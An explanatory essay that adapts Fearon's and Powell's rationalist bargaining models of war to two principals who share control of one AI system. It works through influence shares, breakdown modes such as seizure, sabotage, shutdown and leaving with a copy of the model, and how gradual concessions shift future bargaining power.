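# Bargaining over control of a shared AI when each side's share changes its future bargaining power

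## Why parties who would gain from a deal can still fail to reach one

When two or more parties, such as states, companies or groups, own one AI system, they have to settle what it works towards and how much say each of them has. Each party is a *principal*, meaning someone on whose behalf an agent acts, and each holds an *influence share*, a fraction of control over the AI's objectives. The principals can renegotiate these shares, but this is difficult because a share in a capable AI may give its holder a better chance of winning the next dispute as well as a benefit from the AI's output. If it does, every concession changes the terms of the negotiation after it.

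Political scientists have studied a closely related problem for three decades in models of war, where states take the place of principals and territory takes the place of control. The running example below, in which two principals, A and B, own one AI, is based on those models and is not a published result.

### Conflict as a costly lottery

If A and B fall out, either could try to settle the matter outside their agreement by seizing the system, sabotaging it, shutting it down, or leaving to build a rival. Any such attempt is a *breakdown*. It involves some loss, and nobody knows in advance how it will end. The political scientist James Fearon treated war the same way in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), as a lottery in which both sides lose something whatever the outcome.

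In Fearon's example, two people, A and B, are dividing $100. If they fight over it, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum. Here the dollars stand for millions, and the sum is the value of the AI's work. A's expected payoff from fighting, meaning the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their chances, is half of $100 million minus the $20 million cost, or $30 million. B's is the same. This is each side's *disagreement payoff*, what it can secure if bargaining fails, and neither should accept less in a deal. The two payoffs add up to only $60 million of the $100 million available, so any split that gives A between $30 million and $70 million leaves both better off than fighting.

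In general, let the whole stake be worth 1, let p be A's chance of prevailing in a fight, and let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the fight to A and to B. A prefers any share above p − c₁ to fighting, and B prefers any outcome in which A's share is below p + c₂. The shares between those two points form the *bargaining range*. Its width is c₁ + c₂, the amount the two sides save by not fighting, also called the bargaining surplus. If each side's cost is 0.2 and A's chance of prevailing rises from 50% to 70%, the range moves from 30–70% to 50–90%. A stronger party can insist on more, but there is still a deal that both prefer to a fight.

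Real breakdowns need not be all or nothing. According to the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bargaining Model of War*, p can equally stand for the proportion of the stake that A ends up with, since the expected payoff is the same.

Fearon's result assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the stake finely enough to land inside the range. The last assumption looks the most doubtful for an AI. If A wants the system's research published and B wants it kept secret, there may be no halfway point. Fearon answers that parties can usually pay each other, trade one issue against another, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that even if the stake is truly indivisible, both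 sides should prefer a draw to a fight, because a draw can give each side the same odds of winning without the damage. They may still fail to agree on one because the loser might refuse to hand over the stake. Powell compares this to arbitration, which does little good if the losing party can ignore the ruling.

### Working backwards from the last move

Where A and B settle within the range depends on who makes the offers, and we can work it out by starting from the last offer. Suppose A makes one final proposal, and B can either accept it or reject it, which causes a breakdown. A breakdown at that point is worth $30 million to B, so B will accept anything better, and modelers usually assume that B also accepts exactly $30 million. A can predict this, so it demands $70 million.

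Even if B has sworn to end the talks over any offer below half, A can ignore the threat, because carrying it out once A has made such an offer gains B nothing. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives an everyday example. A seller whose buyer has already offered £60,000 cannot get more by pointing to another buyer who would pay £59,000, because she would not walk away from the higher offer.

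Game theorists call the result of this reasoning a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which is a plan for each player such that no player would gain by departing from its own plan at any point in the game, whatever has happened before. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed the idea in 1965. It rules out empty threats and, for the same reason, empty promises.

### Why fight at all?

If there is always a deal that both parties would prefer to fighting, an explanation of why they fight has to show why they didn't make that deal. A may expect to win more than it loses by fighting, but this doesn't explain the fight, because A would do better still by getting the same amount through a deal and avoiding the losses. The lack of a court or police force over the parties explains why they are free to fight, but not why they would choose an outcome that leaves both worse off than an agreement they could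 have signed beforehand.

One explanation that passes this test is *private information*. If A and B were each certain of winning, each would value a breakdown at $80 million, and no division of $100 million gives both of them $80 million. But rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds, so they can disagree like this only if one knows something the other doesn't. Sharing that information is difficult because each side wants good terms as well as a deal, which gives it a reason to bluff, and because revealing an advantage can destroy it.

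Fearon illustrates this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how good its reformed army was, but the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it. Two owners of an AI could face the same problem. If A has found a flaw that would let it lock B out, A cannot prove this to B without revealing what B needs to repair.

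Even when B recognizes that it doesn't know the least A would accept, it may rationally risk a refusal. A is more likely to accept a larger offer, but a larger offer leaves B with less, so B's best offer usually leaves some chance that A will refuse.

Private information surely contributes to many conflicts, but Powell doubts that it explains the long ones. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted ten years or more, and after a few years of fighting each side generally has a good idea of what the other can do. In models where private information is the only obstacle, the two sides always settle once they are fully informed, however much one of them has to concede. Yet Britain in 1939 had become less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell concedes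 that no theorem supports the move away from informational explanations and calls it a research "bet", which seems about the right amount of confidence. Models that follow this approach assume that everybody knows everything, in order to see why bargaining can still fail.

A deal that both sides prefer to conflict can still fail because of a *commitment problem*, meaning that one side would later gain by breaking the deal and nobody could stop it. Powell uses a stricter definition, under which every equilibrium of the game leaves the players worse off than another feasible outcome would, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

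A two-round example adapted from the MIT slides illustrates the mechanism. A and B now have $100 million to divide this year and another $100 million next year. A's chance of prevailing is 30% this year, and both know it will be 70% next year. A breakdown still costs each side $20 million, and a breakdown this year decides who gets the money in both years.

Next year, B's disagreement payoff will be 30 less 20, or 10, so A will demand 90 and B will accept. If B fights this year, it expects 70 for each of the two years, less the 20 lost in fighting, for a total of 120. If B doesn't fight, the most A can give it is all 100 this year and 10 next year, for a total of 110. B therefore fights this year, which leaves A with an expected payoff of 40.

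Both could have done better. If A could have made a binding promise to give B everything this year and 30 next year, both would have agreed, and B would have had 130 and A 70. But both know that B will settle for 10 next year rather than fight, and that nothing will hold A to a promise of 30. More discussion wouldn't help, because neither side is mistaken about the situation.

The example counts next year's money at full value, but people usually value it somewhat less than money today. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, $100 million next year is worth $90 million today, and $100 million the year after is worth $81 million. An income of 1 every year forever, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10.

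Patience is normally an advantage in bargaining, as Muthoo explains, because the party in less of a hurry can hold out for more. Here it prevents a deal, because B cares about the future and will not wait for a worse one. If B gave next year only half weight, fighting would be worth 85 to it (70, plus half of 70, less 20), and A could avoid a fight by offering B 80 this year.

### Stakes that arm their holder

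Fearon described three situations that produce commitment problems. The two-round example belongs to the first, *a coming shift in power*. The declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon reads part of German thinking in 1914 this way: Russia was growing, a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and no Russian promise to hold back would have been enforceable. He claims that this made German leaders more willing to risk a war, not that it caused the war by itself.

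A deal can also fail because there is *an advantage to striking first*. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. In the running case, suppose that whichever owner moves first prevails three times in four. Each can then expect 75 less 20, or 55, by striking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them 55. Fearon doubts that leaders often face a case this extreme. More often, an advantage to moving first narrows the range of workable deals, and other problems then prevent agreement.

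Fearon's remaining situation involves *stakes that are themselves sources of power*. Territory is the standard example. Whoever holds the Golan Heights has both land and a position from which to fight the next war. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to bind himself may have led or contributed to the war. Powell later traced all three of Fearon's situations to large, rapid shifts in power. With stakes like the islands, the bargain itself causes the shift. In the two-round example, A's odds improved whatever the parties agreed, whereas Finland could have kept the balance of power unchanged by conceding nothing, though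 that would have left Stalin unsatisfied.

Suppose A and B divide a sum of money that each will spend on its own enjoyment. If A gets 60 and B gets 40, the odds in a fight over next year's sum stay the same. Now suppose they divide a mountain pass. It brings in tolls, which they could share like any other money, but whoever holds it also controls the road into B's valley. Say that B cedes the pass to keep the peace, and this raises A's chance of winning a fight from 50% to 70%. If a fight over a total of 100 would cost each side 20, the range of shares for A that both sides would accept moves from 30–70 to 50–90. A split that gives A 45 was acceptable to both before the concession, but afterwards A would rather fight than accept it.

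*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) was the first paper to model this problem explicitly as a sequence of bargains, in which each division determines what each side would get if the next negotiation failed. The paper also gives examples outside war. When firms bargain over market shares, the one with the larger share may do better in a price war. When political parties negotiate an electoral system, they also determine how strong each will be in the legislature that can later amend it. Ethnic groups in an unstable democracy may fear that any power they concede will help the other side gain more.

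Control of a shared AI can resemble the money or the pass, depending on what the AI can do for whoever directs it. Let A's influence share be x, from 0 to 1, and let the *success function* p(x) be A's chance of prevailing in a breakdown, given the share it already holds. If the AI only earns an income that both principals consume, p(x) is the same at every x, and A and B are dividing money. If a larger share lets A use the AI for work that would help A in a dispute with B, p(x) rises with x. B then cannot judge a proposed division by this year's output alone, because the division also sets what A can demand next year.

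## How influence over a shared AI becomes future leverage

Influence over an AI is harder to measure than territory, so A and B have to agree on what a share consists of before they can bargain over shares.

One possibility is *weights on their goals*. The AI scores each action by how well it serves A and how well it serves B, multiplies the scores by x and 1 − x, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study an AI that acts for two principals with different goals. They look for policies that can't be improved for one principal without making the other worse off. If the principals agree about how the world works, every such policy maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights, so some x describes it. (If they disagree, the weights should shift over time toward whoever predicts better.)

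A and B could instead divide *votes* over the AI's instructions and retraining. The most concrete design is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note on how several countries could jointly own an AI able to do almost all economically useful work. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founding countries would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that keep to the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies that invest would get none. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what goals to train into the AI, would need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

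They could also divide *working time*, so that A directs the AI for 60% of its computing hours and B for 40%. This is the simplest scheme because nobody has to combine A's aims with B's, but someone still has to decide how to train the shared AI.

### A share of influence is not a share of the outcome

Suppose the AI divides one resource between A and B, giving a fraction s to A and the rest to B. It chooses s to maximize x·U(A) + (1 − x)·U(B), where U(A) and U(B) measure how much each principal values its portion.

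If both utilities are logarithmic, each doubling of a principal's resources is worth the same to it, and the AI maximizes x·ln(s) + (1 − x)·ln(1 − s). This total is highest when giving A slightly more would add as much through A as it takes away through B. At that point x/s = (1 − x)/(1 − s), which means s = x, so a principal with 60% of the influence gets 60% of the resource.

If both utilities are linear, every unit is worth the same. The total is then x·s + (1 − x)·(1 − s), which equals (1 − x) + (2x − 1)·s. This rises with s when x is above one half and falls when x is below it, so the AI gives A the whole resource if A has 51% of the influence and none of it if A has 49%. At exactly one half, every division gives the same total.

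Critch and Russell give an example that falls between these cases. Alice and Bob own a robot that can give either of them a whole cake or split it in half, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. With fixed weights, the robot gives Alice nothing if her weight is below one-third, half the cake if it is between one-third and two-thirds, and all of it above that. Raising her weight from 35% to 65% would therefore get her no more cake, but raising it another two points would get her the whole cake.

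The weights also don't determine each side's share until the principals agree on units for measuring gains, so a dispute about how to measure each side's goals is also a dispute about shares. In the linear case, suppose A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4, but B's gains are measured on a scale that doubles them. A unit for A then adds 0.6 to the total and a unit for B adds 0.8, so the AI gives everything to B.

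A and B can avoid both problems by having the AI maximize x·ln U(A) + (1 − x)·ln U(B), a rule known as the weighted Nash product. Even if their utilities are linear, this gives A a share of exactly x. Doubling one side's scale only adds a constant to the total, so it no longer changes the result. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) includes a theorem that the rule's outcome matches that of a market in which each party's budget is proportional to its weight. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) applies the rule to people who pool money for shared projects, and gives an example in which maximizing the plain sum of utilities would leave one member better off outside the pool. A 49% owner could have a similar reason to leave if a shared AI gave everything to the 51% owner.

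Voting power also changes in steps. With 52% of the votes, the United States would win every ordinary vote in Forethought's project, just as it would with 100%. On major decisions, which need two-thirds, it could block anything but pass nothing alone. A sale of non-voting shares could change that. If companies bought the whole 23% open to later investors, and the two-thirds rule counted only votes that somebody could cast, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. Only the separate requirement for the founders' agreement would then stop it from passing major decisions alone. Forethought doesn't make this calculation, and a treaty could easily prevent this outcome.

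### Fitting the war models to an AI

No published paper appears to model two principals who keep renegotiating control of one AI while their shares alter their bargaining power. Critch and Russell come close, but they leave the principals' control over the system after its creation to future work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain in which one side grows stronger, but the sides are humanity and the AI itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) solves a game between rival countries that agree to pause their separate projects. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) draws on Fearon and Powell to examine how the United States might reassure countries that fear its AI. The analysis below extends the war models to shared control of one AI, a case they don't cover.

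Most of Fearon's model applies directly to a shared AI. Territory corresponds to the influence share, war to breakdown, and a state's chance of winning a war to p(x). A period is the time between one renegotiation and the next. But some of its assumptions fit an AI less well than they fit land.

In Fearon's model, one number determines both what a state enjoys and how well it can fight, and a state with no territory has no chance of winning. But a principal with no weight in a shared AI's goals might still own the building the AI runs in. A's benefit from the AI and A's power in a breakdown are therefore separate quantities, even if both usually rise with x. The benefit may also jump as x changes, as it does at one half in the linear case, whereas in Fearon's model it changes smoothly.

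How quickly a concession changes the odds also matters. Fearon makes the odds in each period depend on the *previous* division, because a state needs time to turn new land into military strength. The other side therefore always has a chance to resist at the old odds. This assumption seems reasonable for an AI that earns A a little more money each year, but it fails if the concession is a password that A can use the same afternoon.

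### How today's share changes tomorrow's odds

The slowest channel is probably *the resources the AI gathers for each side*. If A receives $60 million a year and B receives $40 million, A has $20 million more each year to spend on chips, engineers or lawyers. The effect is gradual unless the AI maximizes a weighted sum of linear utilities, in which case all the income switches to one side as soon as its share passes one half. A later agreement can end the unequal split, but B is unlikely to recover what A has already received.

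*Research and advice* also tend to build up gradually, though one result, such as a way through B's security, can matter more than all the others. They are even harder to reverse than income because B can't make A forget them, and B may not even know about them. In Gan's model, available computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats in secret needs ever less time to reach the frozen frontier, and its rival has less time to respond. In one worked example, the pause can hold only through month 18.9. The countries in Gan's model run separate projects, but two principals who each consult a shared AI in private would have the same reason to worry.

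The AI may also help to design its successor. A principal who can shape that design gains influence in steps, because each training run sets the goals of a more capable system and nothing changes between runs. The principals could go back to the old version if they kept a copy, but this gets harder once they depend on the new one, or once it has helped to design another. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board that would approve the training of large models at each new level of computing power, as well as certain research uses of models inside the project. A seat on such a board would give a principal influence over future models as well as this year's output.

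B might well use a seat like that to block upgrades. In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, humans can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI and keep their current terms. They do so whenever the later bargain would leave them worse off, even if some other later division would have been better for both sides than halting. A binding promise about the later shares would remove the problem. If B takes the humans' place in the model, and A with a successor AI friendlier to it takes the AI's place, B has the same reason to block upgrades that could have benefited both of them.

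*Custody* is usually the most sudden channel. It covers the chips, the access keys and the *model weights*, meaning the numbers that make up the trained AI (not the weights on the principals' goals). *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) takes from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole a distinction between formal authority, the right to have one's choice carried out, and real authority, the capacity to carry it out. Votes give a principal formal authority, and custody gives it real authority. Under Forethought's proposal, half of the project's computing would be in the United States, but each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. Its draft treaty lists nine founders, so six could unlock the whole model, but five couldn't unlock any of it. The owners can move chips back or stop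 supplying new ones, but they can't reliably recover a copied model because it is very hard to prove that the last copy is gone.

Custody gives a side less leverage when others could supply the same thing. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, they compete until each receives no more than its disagreement payoff. Suppose A controls the only source of suitable chips, while B provides electricity that ten other companies would also sell. B has very little leverage compared with A, however essential electricity is.

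*Votes on amending the agreement* resemble the electoral rules that Fearon mentions, since the winners can change how the next vote works. An extra vote usually matters only if it takes its holder past a threshold. Forethought's draft requires two-thirds of the vote to amend the treaty. In a simpler agreement with no other safeguard, a principal that reached two-thirds could rewrite the shares or raise the threshold for changing them again. The change would be formally reversible, but the other principal would no longer have the votes to reverse it.

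### Four kinds of breakdown

*Seizure*, in which one principal takes control of the AI and locks the other out, is the closest to war. The $30 million disagreement payoffs from the running example apply here, and p(x) matters just as it does in Fearon's model. For countries that might otherwise race to build AI, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers which type of agreement would least improve the first defector's chance of winning. The corresponding test for a shared AI is how much A's chance of a successful seizure improves as its share grows.

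The principals' willingness to make a deal also depends on whether their utilities are linear or logarithmic. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers with equal chances of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If their utilities are logarithmic, each values that gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so a deal that gives each 5,000 is far better. If their utilities are linear, the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal, and only the losses from fighting would keep them from taking the gamble.

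*Sabotage* damages the AI without capturing it, for example by corrupting its training data. It lowers what both sides can expect, but it hurts A more if A gets most of its income from the AI and B gets little. B can then gain leverage because its share is small. In Mohseni's model, the leverage one side gets from being able to harm the other depends on how large the harm is relative to what the other can produce, so the same sabotage would be a weaker threat against a more productive owner.

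After a *shutdown*, each principal gets only what it can produce without the AI. If that is nothing, both disagreement payoffs are zero and the bargaining surplus is the whole $100 million, whatever the odds of winning a fight. Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches, mainly in case the United States took over the data centers. If B can reach a switch in time, A pays its $20 million to seize the AI and gains nothing.

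Being able to shut down the AI doesn't get B a good deal, though. If A offers B only $5 million, B's threat to shut down the AI isn't credible, because doing so would leave B with nothing. A shutdown also doesn't return the principals to where they started. Mohseni distinguishes what each side had before the two met from what it would have if bargaining failed now, and the second can be much lower. By the time B shuts down the AI, A may have five years of income and research from it, and B may have dismissed the staff who used to do the AI's work.

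*Leaving with a copy* is the least like war because A keeps the original AI when B copies it, whereas A would lose the Golan Heights if B took them. B might not have to steal the copy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint project that would securely transfer its trained model to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country.

If A and B can each leave with a copy of the AI, the model can't treat separation as a lottery with one winner. Instead of the odds of winning, it needs a value for what each could earn per year with its own copy. Suppose the shared AI earns $100 million a year, while apart A would make $45 million and B $35 million, because they would duplicate work and spend money guarding against each other. Staying together earns $20 million more a year, and any division that gives A between $45 million and $65 million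 is better for both than leaving. Now suppose they would make $60 million and $55 million apart. No division of $100 million can give both that much, so separating is sensible and not a failure of bargaining. The war models rule out this case by assuming that fighting always destroys value.

They also usually assume that a war ends the game, whereas A and B would still be rivals after B left. Fearon suggests a closer version, in which p(x) is how the territory is divided after a war and the states go on bargaining from there. He says work in progress gave very similar results. That version still has one fixed territory, so it would also need the two separate earnings figures, which should account for the expected losses from whatever the rivals do next. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, expects parties who can't agree on a shared machine to fall back on separate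 ones that compete. Between states, this could become an arms race that leaves both with less time to make their systems safe.

B's copy might be less useful than expected. B needs enough chips to run it, and an AI trained to give A's goals 60% of the weight will keep doing so until B retrains it. How much B can earn after leaving therefore depends more on its computing power and engineers than on the share it held.

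### What if the AI is even-handed?

A fairly strong objection to most of this is that the AI might serve A's and B's ordinary aims in proportion to their shares but refuse to help either in a dispute with the other. Influence over its goals would then still be worth having, but it wouldn't help either side gain more of it.

If the odds don't depend on x, Fearon's model supports the objection. If the odds are even, fighting costs B one-fifth of a year's output and the discount factor is 0.9, A demands 52% of the output every year, and its share never grows. B accepts because fighting is worth no more to it than receiving 48% forever. A's share also stays fixed when one side is stronger. A might win 70% of disputes because it has better engineers, but as long as that figure doesn't change with A's share, B can concede a little income without weakening itself.

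An AI that refuses to take part in disputes blocks only some of the ways a larger share can become future leverage. A, with its 60% share, can still save its larger income from the AI and spend it on a fight, so the AI would indirectly fund the dispute. The AI could prevent this by giving both sides equal resources whatever their shares, but then it is unclear what A would gain from holding 60%. Even-handedness also doesn't stop a principal with custody of the model weights and enough chips from retraining the AI to take its side.

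The principals can also change the rule. Forethought's draft treaty suggests a constraint against the AI being loyal to any single country or person, but it treats such constraints as major decisions, so a large enough majority could remove them. Mohseni similarly argues that laws protecting a weak party from a strong one move the problem to whoever enforces them. An AI might be able to help enforce its own neutrality, but the principals would have to agree on that as well.

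Even with the rule safely in place, the AI would have to distinguish ordinary help from help in a dispute. If A asks it to improve security at A's data center, the improvements would keep out both thieves and B.

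## Why small concessions are accepted, and where they lead

In Fearon's 1996 model, B usually gives way a little at a time without a fight, even though a larger share gives A an edge in the next dispute. How much B has left at the end depends mainly on the shape of the success function p(x). One might instead expect B to concede nothing, or to fight early, before it gets any weaker. And if every concession is dangerous, A may take B's refusals more seriously, which would make the current division safer than it looks. Fearon lists several guesses like these and notes that they contradict each other.

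### Who moves when

A and B take the place of the two states in Fearon's model. He doesn't discuss AI, so everything below about AI extends his work.

A starts with a share x₀. In each period t, A chooses a new share, xₜ, and B either accepts it or fights. If B accepts, A gets xₜ for that period, B gets the rest, and the next period starts from xₜ. If B fights, A wins with probability p(xₜ₋₁), which depends on the share A held before its latest demand. The winner gets the whole AI forever.

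Let the AI's output be worth 1 in each period and let δ be 0.9, so that owning the whole AI forever is worth 10. A fight costs each side c, paid once. From here on c is 1, a full period's output, which is five times the $20 million loss in the earlier examples. B's expected payoff from fighting is

(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c

With an even split and even odds, this is 5 − 1 = 4, and A's payoff from fighting is also 4.

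Fearon assumes that p(x) rises continuously from 0 when A has nothing to 1 when A has everything. He also lets A make every offer, which makes the bargaining about as one-sided as possible. He chose this version partly because it is easy to solve, and he later shows how much of the result holds without it.

### The most that B will accept

Accepting a demand gives B another period of peace, but leaves it weaker in the next one. A has no reason to leave B more than it must, so B can expect its position next period to be worth exactly what a fight would be worth then. B is therefore indifferent between fighting and accepting when

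(1 − p(xₜ₋₁))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − xₜ) + δ·[(1 − p(xₜ))/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is the value of fighting now, at the old odds. The right side is one period of B's remaining share, plus the discounted value of fighting next period at the new odds. A's best demand is the xₜ that makes the two sides equal. (B's benefit here is simply its share. Fearon's general version replaces 1 − xₜ with a utility function.)

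The simplest success function is p(x) = x, where a principal with 60% of the influence wins 60% of the time. Multiplying the equation by 1 − δ then gives

1 − xₜ₋₁ − c(1 − δ) = (1 − δ)(1 − xₜ) + δ(1 − xₜ) − δc(1 − δ)

The two terms containing 1 − xₜ add up to 1 − xₜ, so the equation reduces to

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + c(1 − δ)²

With c = 1 and δ = 0.9, A can take another 0.01 in each period, or one percentage point.

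We can check this at an even split. If B fights now, it expects 4. If it accepts 0.49 now, a fight next period will be worth 4.9 − 1 = 3.9, or 3.51 after discounting, so its total is also 0.49 + 3.51 = 4.

If the odds stay at 50% whatever A's share is, as in the example of the even-handed AI, A can demand x₀ + c(1 − δ), or 0.60, immediately but never gets any more. Whether the odds are fixed or follow the share, putting off a fight for one period is worth 0.1 to B, because B avoids a cost of 1 today and faces one worth 0.9 tomorrow. With fixed odds, B loses only 0.1 by giving up 0.1 this period, because it can bargain just as strongly next time. When the odds follow the share, B can't expect to win back anything it gives up, so conceding just 0.01 means losing 0.01 in every period from then on, which is worth 0.1 in total. B therefore resists much harder when the stake affects future power,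 and A needs ten periods to gain what it could demand at once with fixed odds.

### Why nobody fights

For peace to last, there must always be a demand that B would accept, and A must prefer making that demand to fighting.

B's payoff from accepting falls smoothly as A asks for more. B would certainly accept if A asked for nothing, and would usually fight if A asked for everything. In the usual case, B values some demand in between exactly as much as fighting. That demand may be lower than A's current share, in which case A has to make the concession. When B is very weak, it may prefer giving up everything to fighting, and then A takes everything.

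A prefers this demand to a fight because A keeps what both sides save by not fighting. If the two sides start with an even split and even odds, the AI's future output is worth 10 in total, but only 8 if they fight. B gets 4 either way, so A gets 6 from peace and 4 from a fight. Powell gives the same explanation when he restates the model: because B is indifferent, A gets the whole bargaining surplus, and neither side has a reason to fight.

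As in Fearon's 1995 argument, the parties must be able to divide the stake finely and can't be too fond of gambling. The 1996 model also requires a success function without jumps, because otherwise a tiny concession could hurt B far more than A could make up for. The condition on gambling is fairly loose. If the whole AI is worth 1 to each side, the values of their shares only have to add up to at least 1 at every division. The cake in Critch and Russell's example meets this condition, because Alice and Bob each value half a cake at two-thirds of a whole one. If the success function jumps or the stake includes large indivisible pieces, a fight can break out.

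So stakes that strengthen their holder don't cause conflict by themselves. In *Stall Wars*, Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) model states that differ in patience and may fight to hold on to territory for a while. They even expect that stakes of this kind would make peace more likely in that model.

### From an even split to nothing

When p(x) = x, no division stops A's demands. A's share goes from 0.50 to 0.51, then 0.52, and after 50 periods B has nothing. B foresees this from the start and still accepts every step, because fighting would never give it more than accepting.

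Under Fearon's own rules, B could lose everything even sooner. His formula includes a possible cost to B of losing a fight even after A has removed it, but by then the game is over and B gets zero. Once B's share falls to 0.10, a fight is worth 1 − 1 = 0 to B. A could then demand everything left in the 41st period, and B would gain nothing by refusing.

B accepts this partly because the worst of it is far away. At δ = 0.9, B gives the 41st period about 1.5% of the weight it gives the first. If B is a government, the officials who accept the first few concessions will probably have left office long before the last one.

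A more patient B loses its share more slowly. If δ is 0.99, each slice is only 0.0001, and A needs 5,000 periods to get from half to everything. But this exaggerates how much patience protects B, because it treats the damage from a fight as a one-time loss. As Powell points out, such a loss becomes negligible next to the total future benefits as the parties grow more patient. If a fight instead permanently reduces output by 0.1 per period, the damage is equivalent to a single loss of 1 at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.99 each slice is 0.001 and A needs only 500 periods. Permanent damage seems the better assumption for a breakdown that leaves two rival AIs where there used to be one.

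More frequent talks wouldn't speed up B's decline much. Suppose a period is a year, and A and B start renegotiating every six months instead. A fight would then mean losing two six-month periods of output, and δ would be about 0.95, so each concession would be about half a percentage point, still about one point a year. This assumes A can turn its gains into strength within six months.

### Flat and steep success functions

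The steady loss of one point per period depends on the odds matching the share exactly. Fearon compares this case with a family of straight lines,

p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx

where p can't go below 0 or above 1. The odds are even at an even split, and b is the number of percentage points by which A's chance of winning rises when its share rises by one point. The function is flat if b is less than 1 and steep if b is more than 1.

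Solving the indifference equation for these lines shows that A's share stays put at

x* = ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b)

What matters is whether the demands lead towards this share or away from it.

The first case is b = 0.5. Half of A's odds now depend on its share, so its chance of winning stays between 25% and 75% as long as both sides hold some share. From any starting point, the demands move A's share to x* = 0.7. By the time B's concessions have raised A's share to 0.7, A's chance of winning has risen only to 60%. Fighting is then worth 4 − 1 = 3 to B, the same as keeping 0.3 forever, so B will refuse to concede more. If A starts with 0.9 instead, B has a 30% chance of winning and would rather fight than keep only 0.1. A therefore has to give back some of its share, starting with almost two percentage points in the first period.

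With b = 1.5, x* is 0.3 but is now a tipping point. If A starts with exactly 0.3, it stays there. If it starts with a little more, it gains more in every period until B has nothing. From an even split, A's share is about 0.507 after one period. At 0.7, A would win 80% of fights, and B values a fight at only 1. B would much rather keep its 0.3 forever, which would be worth 3, so A can safely demand more.

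If A's share starts below 0.3, A has to appease B with repeated concessions, even though A makes all the offers. A ends up with 0.1 rather than nothing, because B would lose exactly as much by removing A as it would gain from the last tenth of the AI. Fearon compares A's position to that of defeated states that can still bargain with the winner after losing their armies.

The table shows A's share over time when the parties start from an even split.

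| Success function | After 1 period | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds fixed at 50% | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.6 |
| Flat (b = 0.5) | 0.518 | 0.623 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.7 |
| p(x) = x | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 1 |
| Steep (b = 1.5) | 0.507 | 0.581 | 0.694 | 1.000 | 1 |

Fearon doesn't compare the paths this way, but the figures follow from his equations. Over the first ten periods, B loses the least in the steep case, even though that is where A removes it soonest. Each concession there shifts the odds further, so B resists more strongly and A's early demands stay small. The demands grow as B weakens, so small early losses don't show that B's position is safe.

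All four paths are also worth the same to B at the start, because its payoff from fighting at an even split is always 4 and A never leaves it with more. (Fearon's formula gives B very slightly more when A removes it, for the reason above.) A principal that judges an agreement only by its present value therefore has no reason to prefer a flat success function to a steep one, even though it would keep 30% of the influence in one case and lose everything in the other.

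### When A doesn't make all the offers

Fearon tests how much of this depends on A's right to make every offer by allowing any bargaining procedure with a finite number of moves. The procedure can change from one period to the next. The only condition is that either side can always fight instead of accepting a division.

His general result depends on when a party is *dissatisfied*, meaning that it would rather fight now than live with the present division forever. Let u₁(x) be A's benefit per period from a share x. A is dissatisfied at x if

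p(x)/(1 − δ) − c₁ > u₁(x)/(1 − δ), or equivalently p(x) > u₁(x) + c₁(1 − δ)

and B is dissatisfied if 1 − p(x) > u₂(1 − x) + c₂(1 − δ). With the numbers used here, a party is dissatisfied when its chance of winning exceeds its share by more than ten percentage points. A and B can't both be dissatisfied at the same division.

A dissatisfied party already prefers fighting to keeping its present share. If its share kept shrinking, its odds of winning a fight would fall too, so it would fight right away. A peaceful path that moves in only one direction must therefore move in the dissatisfied party's favor.

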